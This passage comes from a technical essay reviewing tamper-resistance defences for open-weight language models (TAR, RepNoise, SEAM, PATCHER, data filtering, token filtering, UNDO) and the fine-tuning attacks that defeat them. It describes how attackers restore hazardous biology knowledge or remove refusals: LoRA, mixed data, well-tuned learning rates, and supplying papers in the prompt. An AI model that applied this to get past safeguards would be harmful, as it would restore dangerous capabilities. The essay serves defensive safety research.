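Here attack(θ) is the set of weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. D_TR is the hazardous text held back from the attacker, and the tamper-resistance loss L_TR is low when the attacked model still does badly on it. D_retain is harmless text. The retain loss is

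L_retain = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

in which L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, h_θ(x) stands for the model's activations on a harmless text x, and h₀(x) for the activations before the second stage began. The squared distance between them stops the defence from disturbing how the model processes everything else. The multipliers λ_TR and λ_retain set the balance. Tamirisa and colleagues used λ_retain = 1 throughout, with λ_TR = 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 for chemical security.

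Calculating the exact gradient of L_TR with respect to the original weights would take a great deal of computation. One step of the attack turns θ₀ into θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇ℓ(θ₀), where η is the learning rate and ℓ is the attacker's loss. A small change δ in θ₀ therefore changes θ₁ by about (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ. For a model with eight billion weights, H has about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Some methods avoid writing H out, but they still have to work back through all 64 steps.

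TAR uses a first-order approximation, which replaces every (I − ηH) with I. This treats the attack as a fixed displacement δ. TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked weights θ + δ and applies it directly to θ, ignoring how a different starting point would have changed δ.

### Why raising the attacker's loss was not enough

MLAC maximises the attacker's own loss. For a language model this is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Tamirisa and colleagues found that training can diverge because this loss has no upper limit. They also found that the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of the simulated attack, while the loss at later steps stayed low, so the attacker was set back only briefly. This fits the formula for progress per step, since a huge loss on a steep slope can fall very fast.

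They had more success maximising entropy,

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. Entropy has a ceiling, which the model reaches when it considers every token equally likely. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so the ceiling is ln 128,256 ≈ 11.76. This also avoids the problem of reversed answers, because a model that considers all tokens equally likely gives the attacker nothing to reverse.

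With this loss, TAR eventually stopped the simulated attacker from making progress at any of the 64 steps. In one real attack of 1,000 steps, entropy stayed near its maximum for about the first 200 steps, and the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7. At that level, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of around 0.1%. The same attack recovered hazardous knowledge in under 20 steps from a model protected by LLMU, an unlearning method.

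### What TAR withstood

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity model with 26 attack configurations and the chemical and cybersecurity models with 24. The attacks varied the learning rate, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), schedule, batch size, dataset and fine-tuning method. Most ran for 500 steps with a batch size of 64, and the group ran each attack with three seeds. The main comparison was with RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper.

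| Subject and model | General accuracy before attack | WMDP accuracy before attack | Average WMDP accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security, undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemical security, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemical security, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
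| Cybersecurity, undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

In biosecurity, the attacks on RMU recovered 88% of the undefended model's margin over guessing, while the attacks on TAR recovered 22%. No earlier method had come close to TAR's result.

The result is an average, though, so a few attacks could have worked. If four of the 26 had restored all of the model's biosecurity knowledge and the rest had left it at its starting accuracy of 28.1%, the average would still have been below 35.2%. Some attacks were also probably weak. Four used the optimisers Adadelta or SGD at learning rates of 2×10⁻⁵ and 4×10⁻⁵, which are low for those optimisers, and two trained only on harmless text.

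Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the range used in training. The attacks simulated during TAR's training all used full-parameter training, and only two of the 26 test attacks used LoRA, so a weakness to LoRA would have had little effect on the average. Attackers would have good reason to use LoRA, because it needs fewer computing resources than full-parameter training.

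The defence also depended on which attacks were simulated during training. An early version of TAR failed against attacks that mixed harmless and hazardous training, with average WMDP accuracy rising to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this type to the training set, that average fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They take this as evidence that developers can patch specific weaknesses, but it also means that developers have to anticipate each attack.

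#### What resistance cost

TAR lowered general accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average. In biosecurity, more than half of the loss came from random mapping, which took the score from 67.3% to 59.7% before the second stage started. Lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 weakened the defence but preserved more general accuracy. The biosecurity model's general accuracy rose from 54.7% to 62.5%, and its WMDP score after attacks rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

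When an attack failed to raise a TAR model's WMDP accuracy, it often lowered the model's general accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable, since preserving the model's abilities is up to the attacker. But they warn that an honest user whose training data happened to include hazardous text could end up with a poor model. When they fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics data without hazardous text, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. That run used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in a typical attack.

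#### A small gain on refusal

TAR did much less to protect refusals. Here L_TR rewarded the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer, and Tamirisa and colleagues note that this does not necessarily flatten the attacker's loss. They attacked the model in five ways with 541 harmful conversations for ten epochs, or about 170 steps at a batch size of 32. On prompts designed to trick models into harmful answers, the attacked TAR model complied 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

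Before any attack, the TAR model was worse than the ordinary one, complying with 31.4% of the prompts instead of 14.7%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, had also fallen from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR therefore seems a poor choice as a refusal safeguard.

### Replacing harmful representations with noise

RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Representation Noising*, doesn't simulate an attacker. It targets the harmful material that refusal training leaves in the model. Rosati and colleagues tried to remove this material from the activations, using the loss

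L = ℓ_stability + α × ℓ_noise − β × ℓ_ascent

in which ℓ_stability is the ordinary loss on harmless text. The term ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training increase it. The term ℓ_noise measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random Gaussian noise, layer by layer, and α and β are weights. If the activations for a harmful text were pure noise, they would contain no information about the text, and the later layers would have nothing to use.

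Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7b-chat. They described an attack's strength by its number of harmful examples and its learning rate, and measured harm with a classifier whose average score runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before attack | 1,000 examples, rate 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 3×10⁻⁵ | 10,000 examples, rate 8×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
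| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The noise term accounted for most of RepNoise's effect. RepNoise lowered MMLU accuracy by about one point, far less than TAR did, and the protected model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original did.

Rosati and colleagues repeated the defence with some of the model's 32 layers frozen to find out where the protection was. The defence failed completely when the first ten layers were frozen. When only the last layer was frozen, the harm score was still 0.08 after an attack with 1,000 examples, but it rose to 0.67 with 10,000. A tester who stopped at 1,000 examples would have judged this version as strong as the one with no frozen layers.

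RepNoise held when the attacker used categories of harm that the defender had left out, such as crime or privacy, as long as the examples came from the same dataset, BeaverTails. It failed when the attacker switched to HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this, and that higher learning rates and more data can also defeat RepNoise. Their claim of resistance to 10,000 examples therefore applies only to BeaverTails at three learning rates. Qi and Wei's group later re-tested RepNoise and TAR and found both more fragile than the original results suggested.

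Removing information also faces a theoretical objection. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs cases in which the released model holds no information about the harmful data and still recovers in one fine-tuning step. It also points out that models that compute exactly the same function can recover at different speeds.

A toy model illustrates the second point. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. Its output is the same with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. One small training step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The second model therefore learns about 50 times faster, even though both contain the same information. Removing information may still help, but a developer can't infer from it how much fine-tuning the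 safeguards can withstand without studying the training itself.

### Making harmful training damage the model

TAR's attackers sometimes ruined the model by accident. SEAM, a method from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tries to make this happen every time. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. An attacker's step moves the weights by −η × g_a, which changes the harmless loss by about

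−η × ‖g_a‖ × ‖g_b‖ × cos(g_a, g_b)

where the cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they are opposed. SEAM trains the model until the cosine is negative. Each step towards harmful answers then increases the loss on harmless text, and a higher learning rate does more damage. The full training loss is

L = L_ul + α × L_up + β × L_sd

The self-destruction term L_sd is the cosine. The unlearning term L_ul raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and damages the model more in the process. The utility term L_up trains the model to refuse the same harmful requests, which also keeps it usable during the defence training. Minimising the cosine would normally require the matrix of second derivatives. H. Wang and colleagues avoid this by calculating each gradient at the current weights and at a point very close by, and using the difference.

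They trained Llama-2-7b for 500 steps this way. Their standard attack used 1,000 harmful examples in batches of 4, or 250 steps. The results below come from a harder version of the test, in which the attacker's examples belonged to seven categories of harm that SEAM's training had not covered. General ability is the average score on four benchmarks, which was 50.9% for the SEAM model before any attack.

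| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10⁻⁵ | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 8×10⁻⁵ | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The undefended model kept a general ability of about 49% or more at every rate. The SEAM model lost almost half its ability at the highest rate, where some of its scores were close to chance. When Wang and colleagues removed the self-destruction term, attacks no longer had this effect.

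In the paper, a model counts as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability is above 30%. No attack compromised the model in the main tests, which varied the number of examples, the optimiser and the fine-tuning method. But by the same rule, the weakest attack in the table narrowly succeeded.

Mixed data seems the more serious threat, because training on harmless examples alongside harmful ones counteracts the damage the trap does to the model. In one test, harmful examples made up 20% of the data. The undefended model reached a harmfulness of 76.6%, while SEAM reached 9.5%, just below the threshold. However, the trap had not worked, as SEAM's general ability was intact at 50.8%. The model would have been fully usable if its harmfulness had risen any further.

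Wang and colleagues report that SEAM also withstood attackers who added a penalty for losing general ability, but they list attacks designed to keep the model capable as future research. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that neither SEAM nor TAR protects against everything an attacker can do without fine-tuning.

### Longer simulated attacks

Other defences simulate much less of an attack than TAR. Booster takes one harmful training step and penalises how much that step lowers the harmful loss. T-Vaccine trains the model to refuse while disturbing activations only in the layers that respond most to harmful training.

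Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed 15 such methods and concluded that each protects only against limited attacks, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. An attacker who keeps training may move the weights outside the protected region. The researchers tested this on six defences, including Booster but not TAR, RepNoise or SEAM. On each of four models, they ran a LoRA attack with 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates.

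In all 72 runs the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished with scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's. However, some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability, and one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low on the Zephyr model throughout. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from earlier research on attacks that alter a model's inputs: testers should check that doubling the length of an attack doesn't make it more successful, because few attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

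A developer could respond by simulating longer attacks. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of TAR's simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, training against longer attacks made the model resist for longer. But TAR simulates a new attack for each of its 750 updates, so the defender has to run 750 attacks while the attacker runs only one.

Using the previous section's method and prices, I estimate that a 500-step attack on the eight-billion-weight model takes about 12 minutes on one H100 and costs about $0.54. This assumes 256 tokens per example, the length to which the group cut some of its data. Simulating 750 such attacks would cost the defender about $400. A 10,000-step attack would cost about $11, and simulating 750 of those would cost about $8,000, not counting the defender's other computation. A company releasing a large model could afford that, but many academic groups could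 not.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a cheaper approach called PATCHER. It runs a long simulated attack once, records the total change to the weights as an attack vector δ, and reuses δ for many defence steps. At each step it trains the model to give safe answers both at its current weights θ and at θ + δ. The paper also estimates how far this kind of training is from the exact calculation. The relative error in the gradient is at most about

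η × (M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train))

T_train is the length of the simulated attack, and T_test is the length of the real one, which the formula assumes is at least as long. M₋ limits the curvature of the attacker's loss, M₊ limits the curvature of the defender's loss, and G limits the ratio of their slopes. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the term with T_test − T_train, which disappears when the lengths match. The term with M₋ × T_test remains because it comes from the first-order approximation, and it grows with every step the attacker adds. The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so the real error may be smaller.

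PATCHER's main reported results are from attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B with harmful examples from BeaverTails, where it reduced attack success by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three tests, relative to the next best method. When the attacker used another dataset, Toxic-DPO, attack success on one of those tests was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% with ordinary safety training, a reduction of only 6%. The BeaverTails results alone would greatly overstate the protection.

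A defence that withstands a longer attack may still fail against a different one. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four defences, mainly on models that generate or classify images. They changed one part of the attack at a time, such as the harmful data or the fine-tuning method, and found that protected models often relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as unprotected ones.

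Two other papers from 2026 focus on the speed of harmful training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* proposes BECON, which moves the released model onto a plateau where the harmful loss is nearly flat. Zloczower and colleagues' account of anchoring defences suggests that an attacker who trains for long enough may reach the edge of the plateau, where the loss falls faster.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tests a defence called SpecDef. It measures the defence's resistance as the average number of training steps, over three seeds, that an attacker needs to relearn WMDP biology, and also reports the accuracy reached. This measure is much closer to a crossing budget than a score after a fixed attack is. In the paper's tests, none of the well-known unlearning methods could prevent relearning once the attacker had searched enough learning rates.

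All of this training is brief compared with the model's original training. TAR's second stage lasts 750 updates, and SEAM's training lasts 500. Casper and colleagues suggest that defences might become more durable if developers trained against a wider variety of attacks, ran the defence for much longer, or started it during pretraining.

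## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Every defence in the previous section starts with a model that has already learned the hazardous material, and tries to make that material hard to reach or relearn. A developer can also remove the material from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance*, the study by O'Brien and colleagues whose attacks supplied the earlier cost estimates, found that models trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning better than the post-training defences it tested. It is less clear how much fine-tuning it takes to undo filtering. *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to 300 million tokens, but a later group that defined recovery differently needed only about 100,000.

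### Uncovering knowledge and supplying it

Unlearning mostly hides knowledge, so an attacker can restore it by fine-tuning the model on data that doesn't contain that knowledge. If the model was never trained on the hazardous text, the attacker has to supply the knowledge.

When hazardous knowledge is filtered out of the training data, an attacker generally has to do more work for each additional fact they want the model to learn. Suppose a test covers 1,000 facts, each from a different scientific paper, and an attacker fine-tunes on 100 of the papers. A model that learned the facts but was trained to suppress them may recover all 1,000, because the fine-tuning reverses whatever was suppressing them. A model that never learned them gains the 100 facts in the data, plus anything it can infer from those. To get the rest, the attacker has to find and process the other 900 papers. This difference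 would explain why, in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but not filtering.

A filtered model can still read English and knows ordinary biology, so it should learn from a virology paper much faster than a network with random weights would. In Henderson and colleagues' terms, filtering shrinks the attacker's head start but probably doesn't remove it.

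### How the filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text, from about 410 million documents. They followed this with 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text that included a lot of science, a stage they call annealing. The filter had two parts:

1. A blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 papers on biology close to bioweapons research and listed their specialised terms. The group kept 6,178 terms that were much more common in these papers than in general biology. A document with fewer than two of the terms passed without further checks, as about 92% of the web documents did.
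2. A classifier. The group trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents. It estimated how likely each flagged document was to contain hazardous material, and the filter removed those above a threshold.

The blocklist alone caught 98% of the hazardous papers in a test set labelled by experts. But only 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and this fell to 44% on a mix closer to ordinary web text. The listed terms include "microcephaly" and "memory B cells", which often appear in harmless medical writing. The classifier was meant to keep some of these harmless documents in the training data.

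The group's "strong filter" used only the blocklist, and removed 8.42% of the web documents (about 34 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" treated the web documents the same way but added the classifier for the annealing documents, removing 4.96% of them. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on a total of 550 billion tokens.

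Filtering takes little compute compared with pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the weak filter uses 0.61% of the training compute, and that a version with both parts throughout uses 0.83%. Both figures include building the classifier.

### What the models knew before any attack

WMDP's biology questions turned out to be easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three large language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options and not the question. The group therefore used two cleaned-up versions of the test:

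- Robust multiple choice leaves out the 405 questions that all three models got right without seeing the question, and keeps 868.
- Verified cloze never shows the model the options side by side. A program works out how probable the model finds each answer after the question, adjusts for length and picks the likeliest. This version has 1,076 questions, since some, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, don't work this way.

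Guessing scores 25% on both. General ability in the table is the average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Model | Robust multiple choice | Verified cloze | MMLU | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering hardly changed general ability, whereas TAR reduced it by about ten points. On cloze questions the filtered models scored no better than guessing, or barely better. On multiple choice they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, perhaps because they retained some knowledge or used shortcuts that the clean-up missed. Unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the low scores, because extra training on multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by the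 same two points.

However, the unfiltered model is a weak baseline because it learned little hazardous knowledge. It has 6.9 billion weights, and the group stopped training once the model passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scores 64.6% on the robust questions. The experiment therefore can't show how well the same filter would work on a model that learns more from the same text.

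### Ten thousand steps

The main attack was the one described earlier, about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the WMDP biology papers. All four runs on each model, both full-parameter and LoRA, used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵. Mixing Wikipedia text into the data didn't make the attack stronger.

They compared filtering with circuit breaking, and with a version of circuit breaking that adds latent adversarial training. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's activations to provoke unwanted answers, then trains the model against them. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute and was delicate, and because other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly.

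The filtered models were the most resistant to fine-tuning on both question formats throughout the 10,000 steps. Adding circuit breaking to filtering might have helped slightly, but teaching the model false biology did not help. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with wrong facts and mixed the results into the annealing data. The models trained on this data learned a little more slowly on multiple choice, but often ended up with higher hazardous-knowledge scores than with filtering alone.

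The abstract says that filtering outperforms post-training defences "by over an order of magnitude". This compares the length of the longest attack on the filtered models, 10,000 steps, with the several hundred steps or fewer that it took to break earlier defences, mostly in other researchers' experiments. The two numbers therefore measure different things, and the earlier failures also came from different models, datasets and batch sizes. The evidence that filtering is more robust is stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap, because the group attacked filtered models and circuit-broken models in the same way.

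### Slower recovery

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, but the evidence suggests that they learned slowly rather than not at all. In a further test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the weakly filtered model on the documents their classifier had scored as most hazardous, and compared this with training on the WMDP papers. After 150 million tokens of each, the WMDP papers had produced noticeably higher scores, especially on cloze questions. The choice of data would not matter if the model were learning nothing from it.

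O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that filtering prevents recovery. They call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the main limit on attackers. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they suggest that a good attack dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars. That is at least a thousand times the $17 of computing in the earlier estimate, though the comparison is rough. Part of the $200,000 paid for test questions that an attacker wouldn't need. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so an attacker would mainly have to choose the right ones.

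The filter, the attack and the test match more closely than they would in practice. The attacker's papers include some that the WMDP questions were based on, which makes the attack harder to withstand than most. But the blocklist came from the same collection, so the filter was also unusually well targeted at what the test covers. A developer worried about real weapons would have to guess which knowledge matters, and the experiment doesn't measure how much a filter based on such guesses would miss.

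### Filtering words instead of documents

Document filters also miss hazardous passages in documents that are mostly harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, which was trained on English web pages but learned some French from short quotations in them. They therefore filter individual tokens. They either leave the unwanted tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder.

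They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the related subject to preserve. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At 521 million weights, they varied how much each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

They measure the filtered model's ignorance as a compute slowdown, which is its training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, token filtering gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, so an unfiltered model could have predicted medical text equally well with less than 1/7,000 of the training compute. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods, which is encouraging for developers of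 large models.

But this slowdown describes the model at release and doesn't measure how long an attacker needs to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

### A much smaller crossing budget

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, directly measured how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to undo filtering. They pretrained their own models, with up to 1.03 billion weights, and again used medicine as the proxy. Their document filter removed the most medical 20% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until its loss on other PubMed papers matched that of an unfiltered model, and counted the training tokens this took. That count is a true crossing budget, with the unfiltered model's loss as the threshold φ. For each model they also searched for the learning rate and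 schedule that reached the threshold soonest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' main attack used a single learning rate.

The table gives the crossing budget in millions of tokens, averaged over three seeds. For the RMU column, Glarou and Jaggi applied the RMU unlearning method to the filtered model after pretraining. The last column adds their own method, which suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining.

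| Weights | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With document filtering alone, the largest model recovered after about 100,000 tokens, roughly three of O'Brien and colleagues' batches. By the earlier formula, that would take a single H100 about a second. The number of tokens needed didn't grow with model size, although Rathi and Radford's slowdown did. A larger filtered model can therefore be further behind an unfiltered one at release and still catch up with the same amount of fine-tuning.

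The figures of 100,000 and 300 million tokens are compatible because the two groups defined recovery differently. Loss on PubMed text measures how well a model predicts the next word of a medical paper. Much of that depends on vocabulary, phrasing and format, which a model can pick up from a few dozen papers. The unfiltered model had trained on roughly four billion tokens that the filter would have removed. Fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens can't have replaced all the facts in those, so the filtered model must have matched the loss mostly by learning how medical papers read. WMDP's cloze questions test particular facts, and are probably a better measure of what an attacker wants.

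Other differences may have contributed too. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models, a broader subject and a better-tuned attack, and they did not test O'Brien and colleagues' models. Their result means that the claim of resistance to 300 million tokens holds for one kind of test and does not extend to medical or scientific fluency in general, but it doesn't refute the claim about 10,000 steps.

#### Suppression during pretraining

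Glarou and Jaggi's own method follows Casper and colleagues' suggestion to start the defence during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, one step raises the model's loss on the documents with the most medical content, which the filter had set aside. Further ordinary training then repairs any damage to other abilities.

At 1.03 billion weights, suppression raised the crossing budget about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens. General ability declined only slightly, with loss on ordinary text 0.01 above the unfiltered model's, but loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the pretraining data, and every method in the study reached the threshold.

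One of their side experiments suggests that a model's scores at release can be a poor guide to the strength of its defence. An optimiser keeps running statistics on past gradients, and the group tried sharing these between ordinary training and suppression. In a model with 224 million weights, medical loss before the attack was about three times as high with shared statistics as with separate ones, so the model appeared to have much less medical knowledge. Yet the attacker needed only 2.5 times as many tokens as for plain filtering, compared with 3.4 times when the statistics were separate. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

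Glarou and Jaggi note that they pretrained each model with only one seed, and that their results for medicine may not hold for hazardous subjects. Both follow-up studies also used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did. Some leading developers say they filter hazardous text from their pretraining data, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

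### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

An attacker can put knowledge in the prompt instead of the weights, since a language model can use any text in its prompt, including documents fetched by a search tool. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 of the WMDP biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but easy for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

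Filtering has a serious limit, because an attacker who has collected papers for fine-tuning could instead paste the relevant one into the prompt, with no training steps. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the papers could also read them, so the model would add little. That seems right for questions that an abstract answers outright, which is the kind their test contains. It is less reassuring if the model can explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't follow it, or can combine several papers into a plan, and their test measures neither ability.

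Circuit breaking partly closes this gap, because it acts on hazardous text whatever its source. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering from the abstracts. But when the group fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts, none of the defences worked. Fine-tuning on harmless text is enough to undo circuit breaking in an unfiltered model, so combining it with filtering may add little to the attacker's work.

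The same weakness can be useful for closed models. A company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for customers it trusts. An open-weight developer doesn't have this control, because users decide what goes into the prompt.

### Facts and behaviours

Filtering works on knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of the training text, but it doesn't seem to work on behaviours such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect on behaviour using two 1.7-billion-weight models from earlier work by Maini and colleagues, one of which was trained without toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples for about 1,200 steps and graded the answers with a modified StrongREJECT scale.

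| Attack | Unfiltered model | Model filtered for harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Before any attack, the filtered model looked safer than the unfiltered one. After fine-tuning the difference was negligible, and the filtered model was more vulnerable to a prompt full of examples of compliance. This is probably because complying takes no special knowledge. A model that can follow ordinary instructions needs only a few examples to learn to follow harmful ones, and filtering out the ability to follow ordinary instructions would make the model useless.

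Maini and colleagues proposed that models need to understand harmful material to reject it reliably. If that were also true of facts, a developer would have to choose between a model that lacks hazardous knowledge and one that reliably refuses harmful requests. Rathi and Radford's results are reassuring, because their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models need to understand harmful behaviours, but not harmful facts, to reject them. This fits both sets of results, but the evidence comes from small models.

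A developer who wants both kinds of safeguard therefore needs to filter the training data to keep out hazardous knowledge and use another method to protect refusals. Developers who make claims about filtered data should specify which safeguard they mean, since a model could resist 10,000 fine-tuning steps on WMDP and still lose its refusals after five.

### Training a fresh model from an unlearned one

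Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who later discovers a hazard or wants to restrict another subject would have to retrain from scratch. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from the finished model instead. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then uses distillation, training a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one (the teacher).

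One experiment shows why the student's starting weights matter. A model that had the unwanted knowledge was fine-tuned to imitate an ideal teacher that had never been trained on it, but a few steps of further fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. When the student instead started from random weights and imitated an unlearned model, it picked up the wanted abilities without the unwanted ones. Training a model to match the outputs of one that lacks the knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge from its weights. The student with random weights had no such knowledge to begin with, and the teacher's outputs gave it little to learn about the unwanted subject.

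The drawback is the amount of computing. On top of the usual six FLOP per weight and token for training the student, a teacher of the same size needs about two to produce its outputs. If distillation takes a share s of the tokens used in pretraining, the extra compute as a fraction of pretraining is roughly

s × (6 + 2) / 6 = 1.33 × s

Distillation on as many tokens as pretraining would cost a third more than the pretraining itself. For a model like the one O'Brien and colleagues trained, which costs about $43,000 to pretrain at the rental price used earlier, distillation would add more than $50,000, while their filter added less than 1% to the cost of training.

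Lee and colleagues' method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), lets the developer avoid starting from scratch. It adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model and distils the original unlearned model into the copy. In its simplest form the noising could be

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × random noise

With α = 0 the student is the unlearned model itself, and a few steps of fine-tuning would restore the hidden knowledge. With α = 1 it is a random network. Values in between leave some useful structure, so the student should need fewer tokens to recover its ordinary abilities, but they may also leave some of the hidden knowledge. If half the tokens were enough, the formula gives extra compute equal to two thirds of that used in pretraining.

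Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, but the tests were small. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the distilled models had at most 500 million weights and faced at most 500 steps of fine-tuning, a twentieth as many as in the longest attacks on the filtered models. Distillation also depends on the unlearning before it, because the student can learn any hazardous knowledge that remains in the teacher's outputs.

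## Searching many attack configurations under a utility limit

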